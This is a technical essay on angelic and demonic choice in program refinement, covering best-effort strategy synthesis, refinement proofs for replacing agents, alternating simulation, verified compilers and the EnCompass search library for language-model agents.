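*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) uses a related idea in reactive synthesis, a field that computes strategies automatically from logical specifications. Standard synthesis returns no strategy if the agent cannot guarantee the whole specification. The paper instead gives each of several objectives a weight and looks for strategies that achieve the highest total weight.

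However, grading does not separate A from B, because an option's grade depends only on its worst outcome. The worst result of A is x = 0, which is also the only result of B, so the largest k is 0 for both.

### Back and von Wright's improved strategies

Back and von Wright's policy for Nim gives up wherever the angel cannot force a win. They consider this reasonable against a perfect opponent but not very useful in practice. If I is the invariant, [Q′] the winning moves and [Q] all the legal moves, they replace the policy {I} ; [Q′] with

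if I then [Q′] else [Q]

The agent now follows the winning policy inside the winning region and makes any legal move outside it. The programmer then narrows the moves outside the region to those after which a careless opponent might restore the invariant.

The proof shows only that the new policy refines the old one and so keeps all its guaranteed wins. Inside the winning region, the agent plays as before. Outside it, the old policy aborted, and every contract refines abort. The same argument would therefore accept any other legal move in the second branch, including B in the small example. As in the first branch, the programmer can remove moves by refinement but uses a heuristic to choose which ones to keep.

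In Nim, the heuristic has little to work with. Suppose that the angel faces four matches and plays the winning policy whenever a mistake by the demon makes that possible:

| Angel's move from 4 | If the demon always takes one | If the demon always takes two |
|---|---|---|
| take one, leaving 3 | angel wins from 2 | angel is left with the last match and loses |
| take two, leaving 2 | angel is left with the last match and loses | demon takes the last match and loses |

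Each move wins against some demon that would defeat the other move. Back and von Wright conclude that they cannot essentially improve the angel's strategy further. They add that choosing at random may be best, because it makes the strategy harder for an opponent to work out.

Continuing to play can still give the angel a good chance of winning. From a pile of 100, the demon has to find the one correct reply 33 times in a row to win. Even from a pile of 7, a demon that replies at random loses three times out of four.

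### Best-effort strategies

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, replace the heuristic with a precise standard. They compare strategies by the environment behaviours that each one defeats, where a behaviour is a complete rule for responding to the agent:

- One strategy dominates another if it achieves the goal against every behaviour against which the other does.
- It strictly dominates the other if it also achieves the goal against at least one more.
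- A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

By this standard, A strictly dominates B, because A succeeds against a demon that picks 1 and B succeeds against none. In Nim with four matches left, neither move dominates the other, so both can belong to best-effort strategies. Aborting at that point cannot be part of a best-effort strategy, because playing on defeats some demons and aborting defeats none.

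Aminof and colleagues also give each point in a play one of three values. A point is winning if the agent can force the goal from there, losing if no environment behaviour would let the agent reach the goal, and pending otherwise.

Hesselink's doubling game, in which the demon may add 1 after each doubling, has winning, pending and losing states. The winning starts are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9. 1 is pending because doubling it leads to 2 if the demon adds nothing, and 0 is pending because doubling it leads to 1 if the demon adds 1. All other starts are losing. A best-effort strategy doubles at 0 and 1, because stopping there would give up the chance of winning.

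If the demon helps and x becomes 2, the strategy must guarantee a win from then on. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes this as a general property of best-effort strategies, which enforce the goal as soon as the environment's cooperation makes that possible.

The analyst can find the pending states by rewriting every demonic choice as angelic, as if the two parties were allies, and using the rules for S.q to calculate the set of starting states again. For the doubling game, this gives {0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 9}, whose two new members are the pending states. The method requires that the demon always has a move, since otherwise the rewriting would turn a release into a breach. The result also depends on how the contract is written. A ⊔ B and B are equal contracts, but after the rewriting only A ⊔ B can reach x = 1.

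### Why a best-effort strategy always exists

A strategy is best-effort exactly when it achieves the best available value at every point to which it can lead. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) uses this fact to construct one:

1. Start with any strategy.
2. Find a point where it achieves less than the best available value, such as a losing continuation where a pending one exists.
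3. From that point on, replace its instructions with those of a strategy that achieves the best value.
4. Repeat for the remaining points, and take the limit of the resulting sequence of strategies.

When the agent can force a win, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. A winning strategy succeeds against every behaviour, so it strictly dominates any strategy that fails against at least one. An agent that adopts the best-effort standard therefore gives up no guarantee.

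Finding a best-effort strategy has the same worst-case complexity as finding a winning one. Aminof and colleagues prove this for goals written in linear temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "a grant eventually follows every request". Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow as an exponential of an exponential in the length of the specification.

Their algorithm solves several games on the same graph. One gives a winning strategy and its winning region, and another gives a cooperative strategy, which reaches the goal if the environment helps. The agent follows the winning strategy inside the winning region and the cooperative strategy everywhere else. This has the form of Back and von Wright's conditional, but the algorithm computes the second branch, which they leave open. The cooperative strategy picks A, whereas "any legal move" would also permit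 B.

*Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) compares three implementations of this algorithm for tasks that end after finitely many steps. The fastest used one graph for all the games and outperformed leading tools that compute only winning strategies. The best-effort problem is no easier, because the algorithm has to compute a winning strategy too, so the advantage must come from the implementation.

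### What dominance leaves undecided

Suppose the angel chooses option C or D, and the demon then picks a number from 1 to 100. C wins if the number is between 1 and 99, and D wins only if it is 100. Neither option dominates the other, so both are best-effort. Dominance compares the sets of behaviours that two strategies defeat, without accounting for the size or likelihood of those sets.

Aminof and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rank such strategies without more information about the environment. An assumption that rules out some of the environment's behaviours can provide this information. For instance, if the demon never picks 100, C strictly dominates D. The assumption may also be about other agents. In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), whether an agent's strategy is best-effort depends on which strategies its peers may use.

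Assumptions need care because, in the calculus, the angel succeeds if the demon breaks one. Aminof and colleagues show how this convention can go wrong, using the example of a droid that loads boxes onto a ship at a space port and wants to survive until someone rescues it. The droid assumes that the port dismantles any droid that stops loading while boxes remain or has not finished when the ship leaves. Under these rules, a droid following a best-effort strategy does not stop loading while boxes remain.

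If the droid also succeeds whenever the port breaks its own rules, working no longer dominates idling. One possible port breaks its rules by sparing the droid if it idles at first, but makes the ship leave early if the droid works, so idling succeeds against this port and working fails. Some idle strategies become best-effort, although any port that follows its rules would dismantle the idle droid.

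The convention is harmless for winning strategies, because they have to succeed against every demon that keeps to the contract. An analyst looking for best-effort strategies should first exclude demons that break the contract, unless the contract is like the one for Nim, where release from it represents a win.

The problem of ties also appears in models with numerical rewards. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that know only a range for the probability of each outcome. In one example, an agent tries to move from a state with no reward to a state with a reward. The first action succeeds with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. Every policy has the same worst-case return, because ξ may be 0. For every other ξ the second action is better, and always taking it is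 the only best-effort policy.

Abate and colleagues prove that some policy is always both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, provided that the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others, which is a standard condition. They also tested how an existing tool, PRISM, breaks ties. An agent had to cross a grid, and each direction had two actions with the same worst-case risk of slipping, though one could have a lower risk in other cases. On a grid with 10,000 states, PRISM chose the better action in 21% of states when it was listed second in the model, and in 85% when it was listed first. Adding a second calculation, which compared the tied policies under the most favourable probabilities, led to the better action being chosen in every state. With the better action listed second, this increased the running time from about 49 to 54 seconds, though on small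 grids it nearly doubled the time.

### Quantifiers and selection functions

The calculations so far show whether a good option exists, but finding it takes a separate argument. In 2010, Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva gave both tasks a common mathematical form, which the *Bar Recursion Tutorial* (2026) summarises. Let X be a set of options, R a set of rewards, and p a function that gives the reward of each option. Given p, a quantifier returns a reward and a selection function returns an option.

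| Rewards | Quantifier | Selection function |
|---|---|---|
| true or false | ∃ returns whether p is true for some option | ε returns an option for which p is true, if there is one |
| numbers | max returns the highest reward | arg max returns an option that earns it |

If three options give rewards of 2, 7 and 4, max returns 7 and arg max returns the second option. In general, a selection function ε fits a quantifier φ if φ(p) = p(ε(p)), where p maps each option to its reward. The option that ε selects then gives the reward that φ returns.

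The rule for the angelic update {R} is a quantifier, because it only determines whether R allows a move into q. A policy for that update is a selection function, because it returns the move. The demon's corresponding quantifiers are "for all" and min.

When p is false for every option, ∃ returns false, but a selection function must still return an option. Every option then satisfies the equation, so a selection function for true-or-false rewards may return either A or B. With a third reward, pending, ranked between losing and winning, arg max selects a winning option if there is one and a pending option otherwise, so it selects A.

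In a contract without repetition, making every angelic choice this way produces a best-effort strategy. If the contract allows repetition, an option that only postpones the decision could tie with one that makes progress, so the agent might postpone it forever.

### Programs that choose by reward

*Smart Choices and the Selection Monad* (Abadi and Plotkin, 2020) builds selection functions into a programming language. The programmer writes "or" between two options and attaches rewards to results, and the implementation makes the choices. For example, a program that can return "true" with a reward of 5 or "false" with a reward of 6 returns "false", because its reward is higher. If two options tie, the program takes the one on the left.

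To explain what such a program means, Abadi and Plotkin use a construction called the selection monad:

S(X) = (X → R) → X

A program that produces a value in X thus becomes a function. Its input gives the reward that the rest of the program would earn for each value in X, and its output is the value to use. Two successive choices, first of x and then of y, work like this:

1. For each possible x, find the y that the second choice would select, and note its reward.
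2. Let the first choice select an x by comparing those rewards.
3. Return the y that goes with that x.

Game theorists call this backward induction. Abadi and Plotkin prove that choosing step by step this way gives the same result as comparing all complete sequences of choices and taking the one with the highest total reward. Their theorem resembles the winning strategy theorem, which also connects a rule for each construct to strategies for the whole game.

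A second language adds probabilities, and its programs maximise expected reward. If reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns 0, A's expected reward is the probability that the environment picks 1, and B's is 0. The program therefore takes A whenever that probability is above zero. It can also rank options that dominance cannot rank. If all 100 numbers are equally likely, C's expected reward is 0.99 and D's is 0.01.

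However, these languages have no demon. Abadi and Plotkin treat a program as a one-player game, and they had only started to explore versions with several players. They did not yet know, for example, whether such a version should favour some players over others.

Choosing the highest reward can also require as much knowledge as the angel has. Abadi and Plotkin discuss a program that searches a sorted list by repeatedly choosing where to split it, with each further step reducing the reward. The best first choice is the position of the item it is looking for, which makes the search unnecessary. They call making this choice unrealistic and suggest approximations, such as training a neural network to predict rewards and then looking for a choice with a high predicted reward. They had explored such approximations only informally.

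*On Reinforcement Learning, Effect Handlers, and the State Monad* (2022) raises the related objection that the selection monad, on its own, has no direct access to rewards and depends on a supplied reward function. Abadi and Plotkin add a second monad to record rewards, but the 2022 paper instead models a learning agent through its changing state.

### The case for yes-or-no goals

Rewards and probabilities allow finer distinctions between options, but someone has to supply them, and errors in them can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one option always earns 1, while another earns 3 with an estimated probability of 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The second has the higher expected reward, 1.5, so the agent chooses it. If the true probability is only 0.2, the expected reward is 0.6, which is less than the certain 1 the agent gave up.

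A winning strategy in the calculus requires a correct list of what the environment may do, but not estimates of how often each action occurs or how much one success is worth compared with another. Probabilistic versions of the calculus replace the yes-or-no answer with a number for each starting state, and they need probabilities to calculate it.

Best-effort strategies keep this advantage because Aminof and colleagues use only a logical description of the goal and the environment, without probabilities or utilities. An agent can therefore secure every win that the calculus guarantees and still prefer A to B when no win is certain. It needs probabilities or utilities only for choices like the one between C and D.

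## Can a refinement proof justify replacing one agent with another?

Someone will eventually want to replace a program that makes an agent's choices with a better one, or the program may propose a change to its own decision rule. Refinement looks like a natural test for such changes. If S is the current program and T its proposed successor, a proof of S ⊑ T shows that T keeps every guarantee that S gives, both on its own and as part of a larger contract. The proof covers every goal, so nobody has to specify which goals matter.

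The test is hard to pass for the same reason. A replacement must also preserve the original agent's ability to achieve goals that nobody has, and this requirement alone rules out most real improvements.

### Why a better move is never a refinement

If S and T are deterministic programs that always terminate, S ⊑ T holds only if S = T (Lemma 26.9 in Back and von Wright's textbook).

Back and von Wright call these programs total functional. They define them by requiring the conjunctivity law and its dual for every collection of goals, including the empty one. The empty collection gives S.true = true and S.∅ = ∅, which rule out abort and miracles. The lemma then follows in four steps:

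1. From a starting state σ, S guarantees the goal "any state", which is the union of all goals that contain a single state. By the dual law, S guarantees at least one of these from σ. It cannot guarantee two, because it would then guarantee their intersection, which is empty. So S always ends in one definite state, f(σ).
2. By the same argument, T ends in one definite state, g(σ).
3. Take the goal "the final state is exactly f(σ)". S guarantees it from σ, so if S ⊑ T, T guarantees it too. Hence g(σ) = f(σ).
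4. This holds for every σ, so S and T are equal.

Equality here concerns only final states, so T may be faster than S or use a different method. For example, a Nim player that searches every continuation and one that computes a remainder are equal if they make the same moves.

Refinement leaves more room if the old program sometimes fails or leaves a choice open. Back and von Wright show that every program obeying the conjunctivity law has the form {p} ; [R], where p contains the states from which it cannot fail and R lists its possible results. From this form, {p} ; [R] ⊑ {p′} ; [R′] holds exactly when:

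- p ⊆ p′, and
- from every state in p, R′ allows only results that R allows.

The successor may work from more starting states and be more predictable than the old program. But wherever the old program already works, the successor can never produce a new result, even if that result would be a better move.

### Two policies for Nim

Compare the policy "always take one match" with the policy that Back and von Wright derive from their proof.

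"Always take one" wins only from piles of 0 and 2. From 2, it leaves one match, which the demon has to take. From 1, it takes the last match and loses. From 3 or 4, the demon can then leave the agent one match. From 5 or more, the demon can keep taking one match until the agent faces 3 or 4. The derived policy wins from every pile whose size is not 1 modulo 3.

Neither "always take one" nor the derived policy refines the other as a rule for a single move, because from a pile of 6 the first guarantees x = 5 and the second guarantees x = 4.

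Now put each policy P into the whole game:

while true do [x ≠ 0] ; P ; {x ≠ 0} ; [Move]

Because this loop never stops normally, the angel can succeed only by being released. The angel can therefore succeed from the same starting states whatever the goal, and these states form the policy's winning region. One such game refines another exactly when its winning region contains the other's. The derived policy's region, {0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, …}, contains {0, 2}, the region for "always take one", so the game with the derived policy refines the game with "always take one".

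The original game, with the free choice {Move}, has the same winning region as the game with the derived policy, so the two games are equal as contracts, even though extracting the policy does not refine the single move.

However, this comparison is based only on guaranteed wins, so the change is still a valid refinement even though it can turn a win into an abort. From a pile of 4, "always take one" wins if the opponent then takes one match, while the derived policy aborts.

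### The result depends on what an observer can see

The games are comparable because the contract hides the pile. Suppose the game stops after one round and leaves the pile visible. From a pile of 6, "always take one" then guarantees "x = 3 or x = 4" and the derived policy guarantees "x = 2 or x = 3", so neither game refines the other.

A contract can also hide too much. If x is the only variable, x := 1 ; x := 0 equals x := 2 ; x := 0, because the last assignment erases the difference. In a contract that hides everything, any program that always terminates can replace any other. If users care how many matches a player took or how long a game lasted, the contract has to record it in a variable that survives to the end, or the proof won't cover it.

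If one part of a contract is refined, so is every contract that contains it, but the converse does not hold. A refinement proof for the move rules alone therefore shows that the replacement is safe everywhere, while a proof for the two whole games shows only that it is safe in Nim. *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* gives an intermediate rule for sequences. The proof about the second component may use the fact that the first has already run, so the replacement needs to be as good as the original only in states that can arise at that point. The rule applies only if the players do not swap roles in the first component.

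### A program that changes its own rule

Suppose a Nim program adopts a new move rule only if it can prove that the new rule refines the old one. If it starts with "always take one", it can never adopt the winning policy unless it compares whole games instead of move rules. Refinement is transitive, so after any number of approved changes, the latest rule still wins from every pile that the first rule won from.

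That conclusion assumes that the latest rule plays the game to the end. Changing rules during play can go wrong even if every change has a valid proof. Take an agent that has to leave a building with two rooms, each with a door to the other room and a door to the street:

- Rule 1 goes from the left room to the right room, and from the right room to the street.
- Rule 2 goes from the right room to the left room, and from the left room to the street.

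Each rule on its own gets the agent out from either room. If the contract hides the route, the two rules refine each other. But an agent that starts in the left room with rule 1 and changes rules after every move walks back and forth forever, and it loses because endless play is a breach.

The problem does not arise if the agent changes rules only finitely often, or if the same variant decreases in every round under every rule. In Nim, the size of the pile is such a variant, so a program can safely switch between winning policies from round to round.

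### Agents that keep interacting

Final states are a poor basis for comparing agents that never stop, such as servers. A common alternative is to check that the old system could do everything the new one can. *Alternating Refinement Relations* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 1998) explained why this is inadequate when a component has an environment. The new component can pass this check by constraining its environment, for example by refusing some of the inputs the environment sends.

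Their solution, alternating simulation, compares what agents can enforce. The analyst picks a group of agents, G, whose abilities the new system has to preserve. Two players, a challenger and a defender, then play a game on the old and new systems together. Each round has four steps:

1. The challenger chooses moves for G in the old system.
2. The defender chooses moves for G in the new system.
3. The challenger chooses moves for all other agents in the new system, which fixes its next state.
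4. The defender chooses moves for all other agents in the old system, so that its next state looks the same.

The defender loses if it cannot find a match and wins if play continues forever. The new system passes if the defender has a winning strategy.

For example, suppose that a client requests file 1 or file 2, and the server delivers it fast or slowly. An observer sees both the file and the speed. Two proposed replacements give different results:

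| New server | Every run was possible before | Client keeps its abilities | Server keeps its abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| delivers either file, always fast | yes | yes | no |
| delivers only file 1, at either speed | yes | no | yes |

In the second row, the challenger has the client request file 2 in the old system, and the defender has no matching request in the new one. The result in the first row depends on whether anyone can observe the server's speed. If nobody can, making the server always fast removes no visible behavior.

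For finite systems, Alur and colleagues prove that the new system passes exactly when it preserves all statements in alternating-time temporal logic that are built from claims about what G can enforce. This condition resembles S ⊑ T, except that the claims can concern ongoing behaviour as well as final states.

Testing a replacement for each agent separately is not enough. Suppose a safe opens only if two people both turn their keys, and its replacement never opens. Either person alone could only keep the old safe shut, and the new one stays shut, so the replacement passes for each of them. It fails for the two as a group, because together they could open the old safe.

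Alternating simulation can also reject a replacement that refinement accepts. The earlier contracts A and B, which are equal in the calculus, can serve as the old and the new system:

- old: (x := 1 ⊔ x := 2) ⊓ (x := 1 ⊔ x := 3)
- new: x := 1 ⊔ (x := 2 ⊓ x := 3)

Suppose G is the angel and only the final value of x is visible. In the new contract, the defender has to choose the angel's move at once. If the angel sets x to 1, the challenger has the old angel take 2 or 3, whichever is available. If the angel leaves the choice to the demon, the challenger has the old angel take 1. The defender loses either way, because the challenger doesn't have to settle on a goal in advance.

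Under a second relation, alternating trace containment, the challenger must announce a complete strategy for G at the start, and the new contract then passes. An algorithm can check alternating simulation in polynomial time, but checking alternating trace containment is EXPTIME-complete. Any system that passes the faster test also passes the slower one, so it is safe to use the faster test first. *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans, 2019) connects both relations to those that engineers use to test a system against a model of its inputs and outputs.

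### Comparing both agents with a specification

Two different deterministic programs can never refine each other, but both may refine a looser specification. For instance, a user who relies only on the specification "x becomes a digit" can replace x := 3 with x := 7. The user may lose goals that the old program happened to guarantee beyond the specification.

*Refinement-Based Game Semantics for Certified Abstraction Layers* (Koenig and Shao, 2020) extends this approach to components that exchange messages with their environment. One example is a component that doubles a number. The environment starts the component, the component requests x, the environment returns n, and the component writes 2n. A looser specification also allows it to write 2n − 1 or 2n + 1.

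The specification has to distinguish the environment's choice of n from the component's choice of error, so Koenig and Shao make the first angelic and the second demonic. An implementation of the angelic choice C₁ ⊔ C₂ has to refine both C₁ and C₂, because the environment can demand either. For the demonic choice C₁ ⊓ C₂, the implementer is free to pick, and the implementation needs to refine only one of them.

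Traditional game semantics describes a component's strategy as a set of possible exchanges, which is too coarse for the tolerant specification. The three permitted answers have nothing in common after the component requests x, so their greatest lower bound requires only the request. Koenig and Shao instead represent a specification as a set of acceptable strategies. A strategy belongs to the tolerant specification if, for every n, it includes an exchange with an error of at most 1. Components that always write 2n and components that always write 2n + 1 both qualify.

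Koenig and Shao's work grew out of CertiKOS, an operating system kernel whose developers verified it in several dozen layers. Each layer uses the services of the one below and offers new services to the one above. Koenig and Shao illustrate this with a queue that holds at most N elements. The upper layer offers operations to add an element and to remove the oldest. The lower layer offers an array and two counters that mark where to read and write next.

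Many array states represent the same queue. With N = 4, two elements may occupy positions 0 and 1, or positions 3 and 0. When an operation ends, the implementation may pick any array state that represents the new queue, so this choice is demonic. If a client adds to a full queue or removes from an empty one, the specification is abort, so the implementation may do anything.

Koenig and Shao then hide the queue's state, leaving only calls and answers visible. Two queues with different internal data can now be equal, and we can justify replacing one with the other without reasoning about arrays.

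### Verified systems with both kinds of choice

Most real programming languages have only demonic choices, such as random numbers and the timing of parallel processes. According to *Verifying Programs with Logic and Extended Proof Rules* (2023), angelic choice often enters instead through the logic used to prove properties of the programs.

*DimSum* (Sammler, Spies et al., 2023) uses both kinds of choice to verify programs whose components are written in different languages. The languages are Rec, a simple relative of C, and Asm, a simple assembly language. A wrapper translates between them, for example by turning a function call in Rec into a jump in Asm with the arguments in registers. Angelic and demonic choices in the wrapper express what a component may assume about its environment and what it guarantees in return. This technique comes from a framework called Conditional Contextual Refinement.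 The *DimSum* proofs are written in Coq, software that checks every step.

One verified program shifts the contents of an array and prints 1 and then 2. To avoid overwriting data it has yet to copy, it must check which of two memory addresses comes first. Rec cannot compare addresses in different blocks of memory, so a small Asm routine makes the comparison.

The proof replaces this routine with a specification. If both addresses are in the same block, the routine must answer correctly. If they are in different blocks, it may answer true or false, and either is harmless because arrays in different blocks cannot overlap. Any routine that meets the specification can replace the original without a new proof of the rest of the program.

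Sammler and colleagues also verified a library that lets two functions pass control back and forth, and an optimising compiler from Rec to Asm. However, they proved only safety properties, meaning that nothing bad happens, so a program that ran forever without printing anything would satisfy their notion of refinement.

Others have questioned how far the method scales. *Symbolic Parallel Composition for Multi-language Protocol Verification* (2025) points out that m languages need m² wrappers. It also notes that DimSum does not model probabilities or limit an attacker's running time, both of which matter for security protocols. *Fully Composable and Adequate Verified Compilation with Direct Refinements between Open Modules* (2023) leaves open whether the wrappers can support more complicated languages and compiler optimisations.

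Zhang, Koenig and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Compositional Verification and Certified Compilation with a Three-Dimensional Refinement Algebra*, also use Coq to reason about refinement between components. In their running example, an assembly program writes a coded message and a C program decodes it. The programs share a library and communicate through a pipe. The framework combines proofs about individual components, about different levels of detail, and about separate parts of the state. Its applications include a new version of the layer method from CertiKOS.

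Angelic choice can also replace demonic choice in a proof about parallel programs. Normally such a proof has to cover every order in which a scheduler might run the parallel steps. *All for One and One for All* (2025) considers internally deterministic programs, for which verifying one order is enough. Its logic, Angelic, lets the person writing the proof pick that order, for instance by verifying the parallel parts one after the other. The proof also has to show that the program terminates. Any scheduler can then replace the one in the proof.

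## How do working systems resolve angelic choice?

No computer has a built-in operation that always picks the right option, so a system with angelic choices needs a substitute for the angel, such as a solver, a planner, a language model or the programmer. The guarantee on the result depends mostly on how the system checks the substitute's choices.

### Angelic programming

*Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* (Barman, Bodík and colleagues, 2010) uses angelic choice as a stand-in for code that a programmer has not yet written. The programmer writes "choose" wherever they do not know which value to compute, and adds assertions that a correct run must satisfy. For each test input, a solver looks for values that let the program finish without violating an assertion. It prints the sequences of values that work, called traces. The programmer studies the traces, guesses the rule behind them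 and replaces a "choose" with ordinary code. The finished program contains no "choose", so unlike Floyd's programs, it does not have to search for these values when it runs.

Their first example is a sorting problem from Dijkstra. A row contains red, white and blue pebbles, and the program has to put them in that order by swapping pairs. It may examine each pebble's colour only once and has a fixed amount of memory. The programmer starts by asking whether swaps are enough at all:

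while choose do swap(choose(n), choose(n))

Here n is the number of pebbles, and choose(n) returns a position from 0 to n − 1. For the row blue, white, red, white, red, white, blue, one trace swaps positions 0 and 2, then 1 and 4, then 2 and 5. This sorts the row, but so do thousands of other traces, and they follow no visible rule. The programmer then narrows the choices:

1. The program goes through the row from left to right and swaps each pebble with one that the solver chooses. The solver still finds traces. In some of them, it ends by moving red pebbles to the left and blue ones to the right.
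2. The programmer replaces the solver's choice with code that builds a red zone on the left and a blue zone on the right. Now the solver finds no trace. A failed run shows that a swap can bring a blue pebble into the current position, and the program then moves on and never returns to it.
3. The programmer lets the solver decide when to move on. Traces reappear, and they suggest staying put after sending a blue pebble to the right, because the program has not yet examined the pebble that replaces it.
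4. One "choose" remains, which decides when to stop. The programmer replaces it with a test for whether the current position has reached the blue zone.

The failure in step 2 is more conclusive than the successes. If an exhaustive search finds no trace for some input, no code can replace the remaining choices, because code could only produce values the search has already ruled out. A success covers only the inputs tested. Even if the solver could succeed on every input, there might be no ordinary program that makes the same choices within the memory limit.

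The solver may also succeed in a way that is useless to the programmer. Barman and colleagues describe a program for reversing a linked list, in which each element stores the address of the next. The draft overwrote an address before reading it, so the program could no longer walk down the list. The solver still found traces by jumping to the last element in the first round and working backwards. For a list of n elements, all these traces took at least n + 1 rounds, so limiting the loop to n rounds exposed the mistake.

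Their hardest example is the Deutsch-Schorr-Waite algorithm, which marks every node that a program can reach in a graph. A marking algorithm normally keeps a stack of nodes to return to. This one has no memory for a stack, so it temporarily stores the information in the graph's own links. To separate the stack from the rest of the algorithm, Barman and colleagues designed a "parasitic stack", which borrows links from the graph and later restores them. They left the solver to decide which link to borrow, what to store in it and how to restore it.

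The stack might have to store four values but had room for only two. The traces showed that it did not have to store the old value of the borrowed link, because the rest of the algorithm could supply that value when it was needed again. The traces also exposed a bug. The solver rearranged the values the same way in every call except the first, where the programmers had passed two arguments in the wrong order.

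The method depends on how many combinations the solver can handle. Barman and colleagues tested two solvers on a program that inserts n nodes into a binary tree, which allows 2ⁿ⁻¹ · n! combinations, only one of them correct. A backtracking solver handled about 10⁹ combinations, or roughly 10 nodes, while one that translated the program into a logical formula handled 8 × 10²⁰, or 18 nodes.

Barman and colleagues run all these checks on a small set of test inputs. They acknowledge that the finished program comes with no stronger guarantee than one written by ordinary test-driven development.

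### Planning before the details are settled

Searching complete runs is impractical for long tasks. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions as small as reading a word or pressing a key. A planner needs high-level actions, such as giving a conference talk, and has to reason about them before deciding how to carry them out.

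In 2007, Marthi, Russell and Wolfe proposed describing a high-level action by its reachable set, which contains every state the agent can bring about by choosing how to carry out the action. The choice is angelic because the agent will later settle the details in its own interest. In the language of contracts, a high-level action is an angelic update, and a plan works if its reachable set contains at least one goal state. For a plan with two actions, the planner collects the states reachable by the first action, then every state reachable from any of them by the second.

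Exact reachable sets may be too complicated to compute, so the planner uses two approximations. The lower set contains only states that the agent can certainly reach, and the upper set contains every state that it might be able to reach. Suppose that an action can in fact bring x to 2, 3 or 5, but the planner knows only that the lower set is {3} and the upper set is {2, 3, 4, 5}:

| Goal | In the lower set? | In the upper set? | Planner's decision |
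|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | yes | yes | commit to the plan |
| x = 7 | no | no | discard the plan |
| x = 5 | no | yes | examine the details |
| x = 4 | no | yes | examine the details |

The details will show that x = 5 is possible and x = 4 is not. For the first two goals, the planner can decide without looking at any details.

Committing early also makes the rest of the search smaller. Suppose a plan has three high-level actions, each with ten possible implementations, for 1,000 combinations. Once the planner has shown that the plan works, it can work backwards from a goal state, fixing a state to pass through between consecutive actions. It can then search for each action's implementation separately, trying at most 30 implementations in total. If it picks the intermediate states from the lower sets, each search is certain to succeed.

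Marthi and colleagues show that, under their definition of a high-level solution, every high-level solution has a detailed plan that reaches the goal, and every detailed solution within the hierarchy corresponds to a high-level one. Their planning algorithm is sound and complete, so it returns only plans that work and finds one if one exists. In 2008 they added action costs, which let a planner prove that a high-level plan has the lowest cost before working out its details. They also gave an algorithm for agents that have to act while they are still planning. Because high-level plans are short, such an agent can look much further ahead with the same amount of computation.

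These proofs depend on correct descriptions of the actions. If someone puts 4 in the lower set by mistake, the planner may commit to a plan for x = 4 that nobody can carry out. The method also does not model a demon, so if another agent can interfere during the action, the reachable set may include states that the planner's agent cannot guarantee.

### EnCompass

The planner's kind of reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can list all the model's possible answers or state in advance which ones are good. The model may also answer the same request differently each time. In *ENCOMPASS*, Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2025) adapt angelic choice to this setting, and call their approach probabilistic angelic nondeterminism. They provide a Python library for agents in which ordinary code controls the order of the steps and calls a language model for particular subtasks.

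The programmer puts a statement called "branchpoint" before each unreliable step, typically a call to a language model. A second statement, "record_score", gives the run a number that shows how well it is going. The agent then runs as follows:

1. At each branch point, the library saves the state of the program.
2. A search algorithm picks one of the saved states and makes a copy.
3. The program continues from that copy to the next branch point, with fresh answers from the language model.
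4. The library adds the new state to a tree, and the search repeats from step 2.

When the search ends, the library returns the result of the best run it has found, usually the one with the highest final score.

A program cannot control a language model's answer, so a worst-case analysis would have to treat a single call to the model as a demonic choice. Search makes the choice roughly angelic because the program can discard a bad answer and call the model again.

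The search algorithm is separate from the agent, so a programmer can switch strategies by changing a few parameters. Li and colleagues compare several:

- Global best-of-N runs the whole agent N times and keeps the best result.
- Local best-of-N repeats each step N times and continues from the best result of that step.
- Beam search keeps several of the best partial runs after each step and continues from all of them.

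The largest EnCompass case study is an agent that translates Java programs into Python, with a branch point before each of its five calls to a language model. Adding the search took 75 new lines of code with EnCompass and 423 without it. The score was the percentage of test inputs on which the Java and Python versions gave the same output. On a program of 622 lines, beam search over both files and individual methods scored best for its cost, and was significantly better than every other strategy except the runner-up (p = 0.2). It also did best overall on four larger programs with 5,756 lines in total, when all strategies had about the same budget.

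The second case study uses 60 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the agent infers a rule from about three pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The agent first asks the language model for a rule in words and then for a program that carries it out. With GPT-4o, the results were:

| Strategy | Puzzles solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| one run | 24.0% | $2.85 |
| best of 8 runs | 36.3% | $22.76 |
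| best of 36 runs | 38.7% | $95.98 |
| 8 rules, with 8 programs for each | 38.3% | $88.69 |

The third case study starts from Reflexion, an agent that writes code and revises it after feedback. Li and colleagues tested it on 40 hard programming problems at three budget levels. Searching over its attempts gave about the same accuracy as letting it revise more often, and cost 30 to 40 percent less.

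### How the search differs from an angel

The angel succeeds whenever success is possible, but the puzzle results show that a search can fall far short of that. If each run had an independent 24% chance of solving any given puzzle, at least one of eight runs would succeed on 89% of the puzzles, but choosing the best of eight solved only 36.3%. The likely reason is that the puzzles differ in difficulty and the model almost never finds the right program for some of them, and no search strategy can select an answer that the model does not produce. The selection may also have failed sometimes, because a program can fit all the examples and still be wrong about the new grid.

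A search can miss a good answer even when the model can produce it. If the model gives the right answer once in 100 attempts on average, 16 attempts will all miss it 85% of the time. More attempts reduce this risk but never eliminate it.

Scores given partway through a run can also cause a search to discard the right step. Suppose one first step scores 0.9 but leads to a dead end, while another scores 0.6 and leads to success. A beam search that keeps only one partial run discards the second step. Angelic choice would select that step, because it depends on whether the goal is still reachable afterwards. A wider beam would keep both steps in this example, but a beam of any fixed width can fail if enough scores are misleading.

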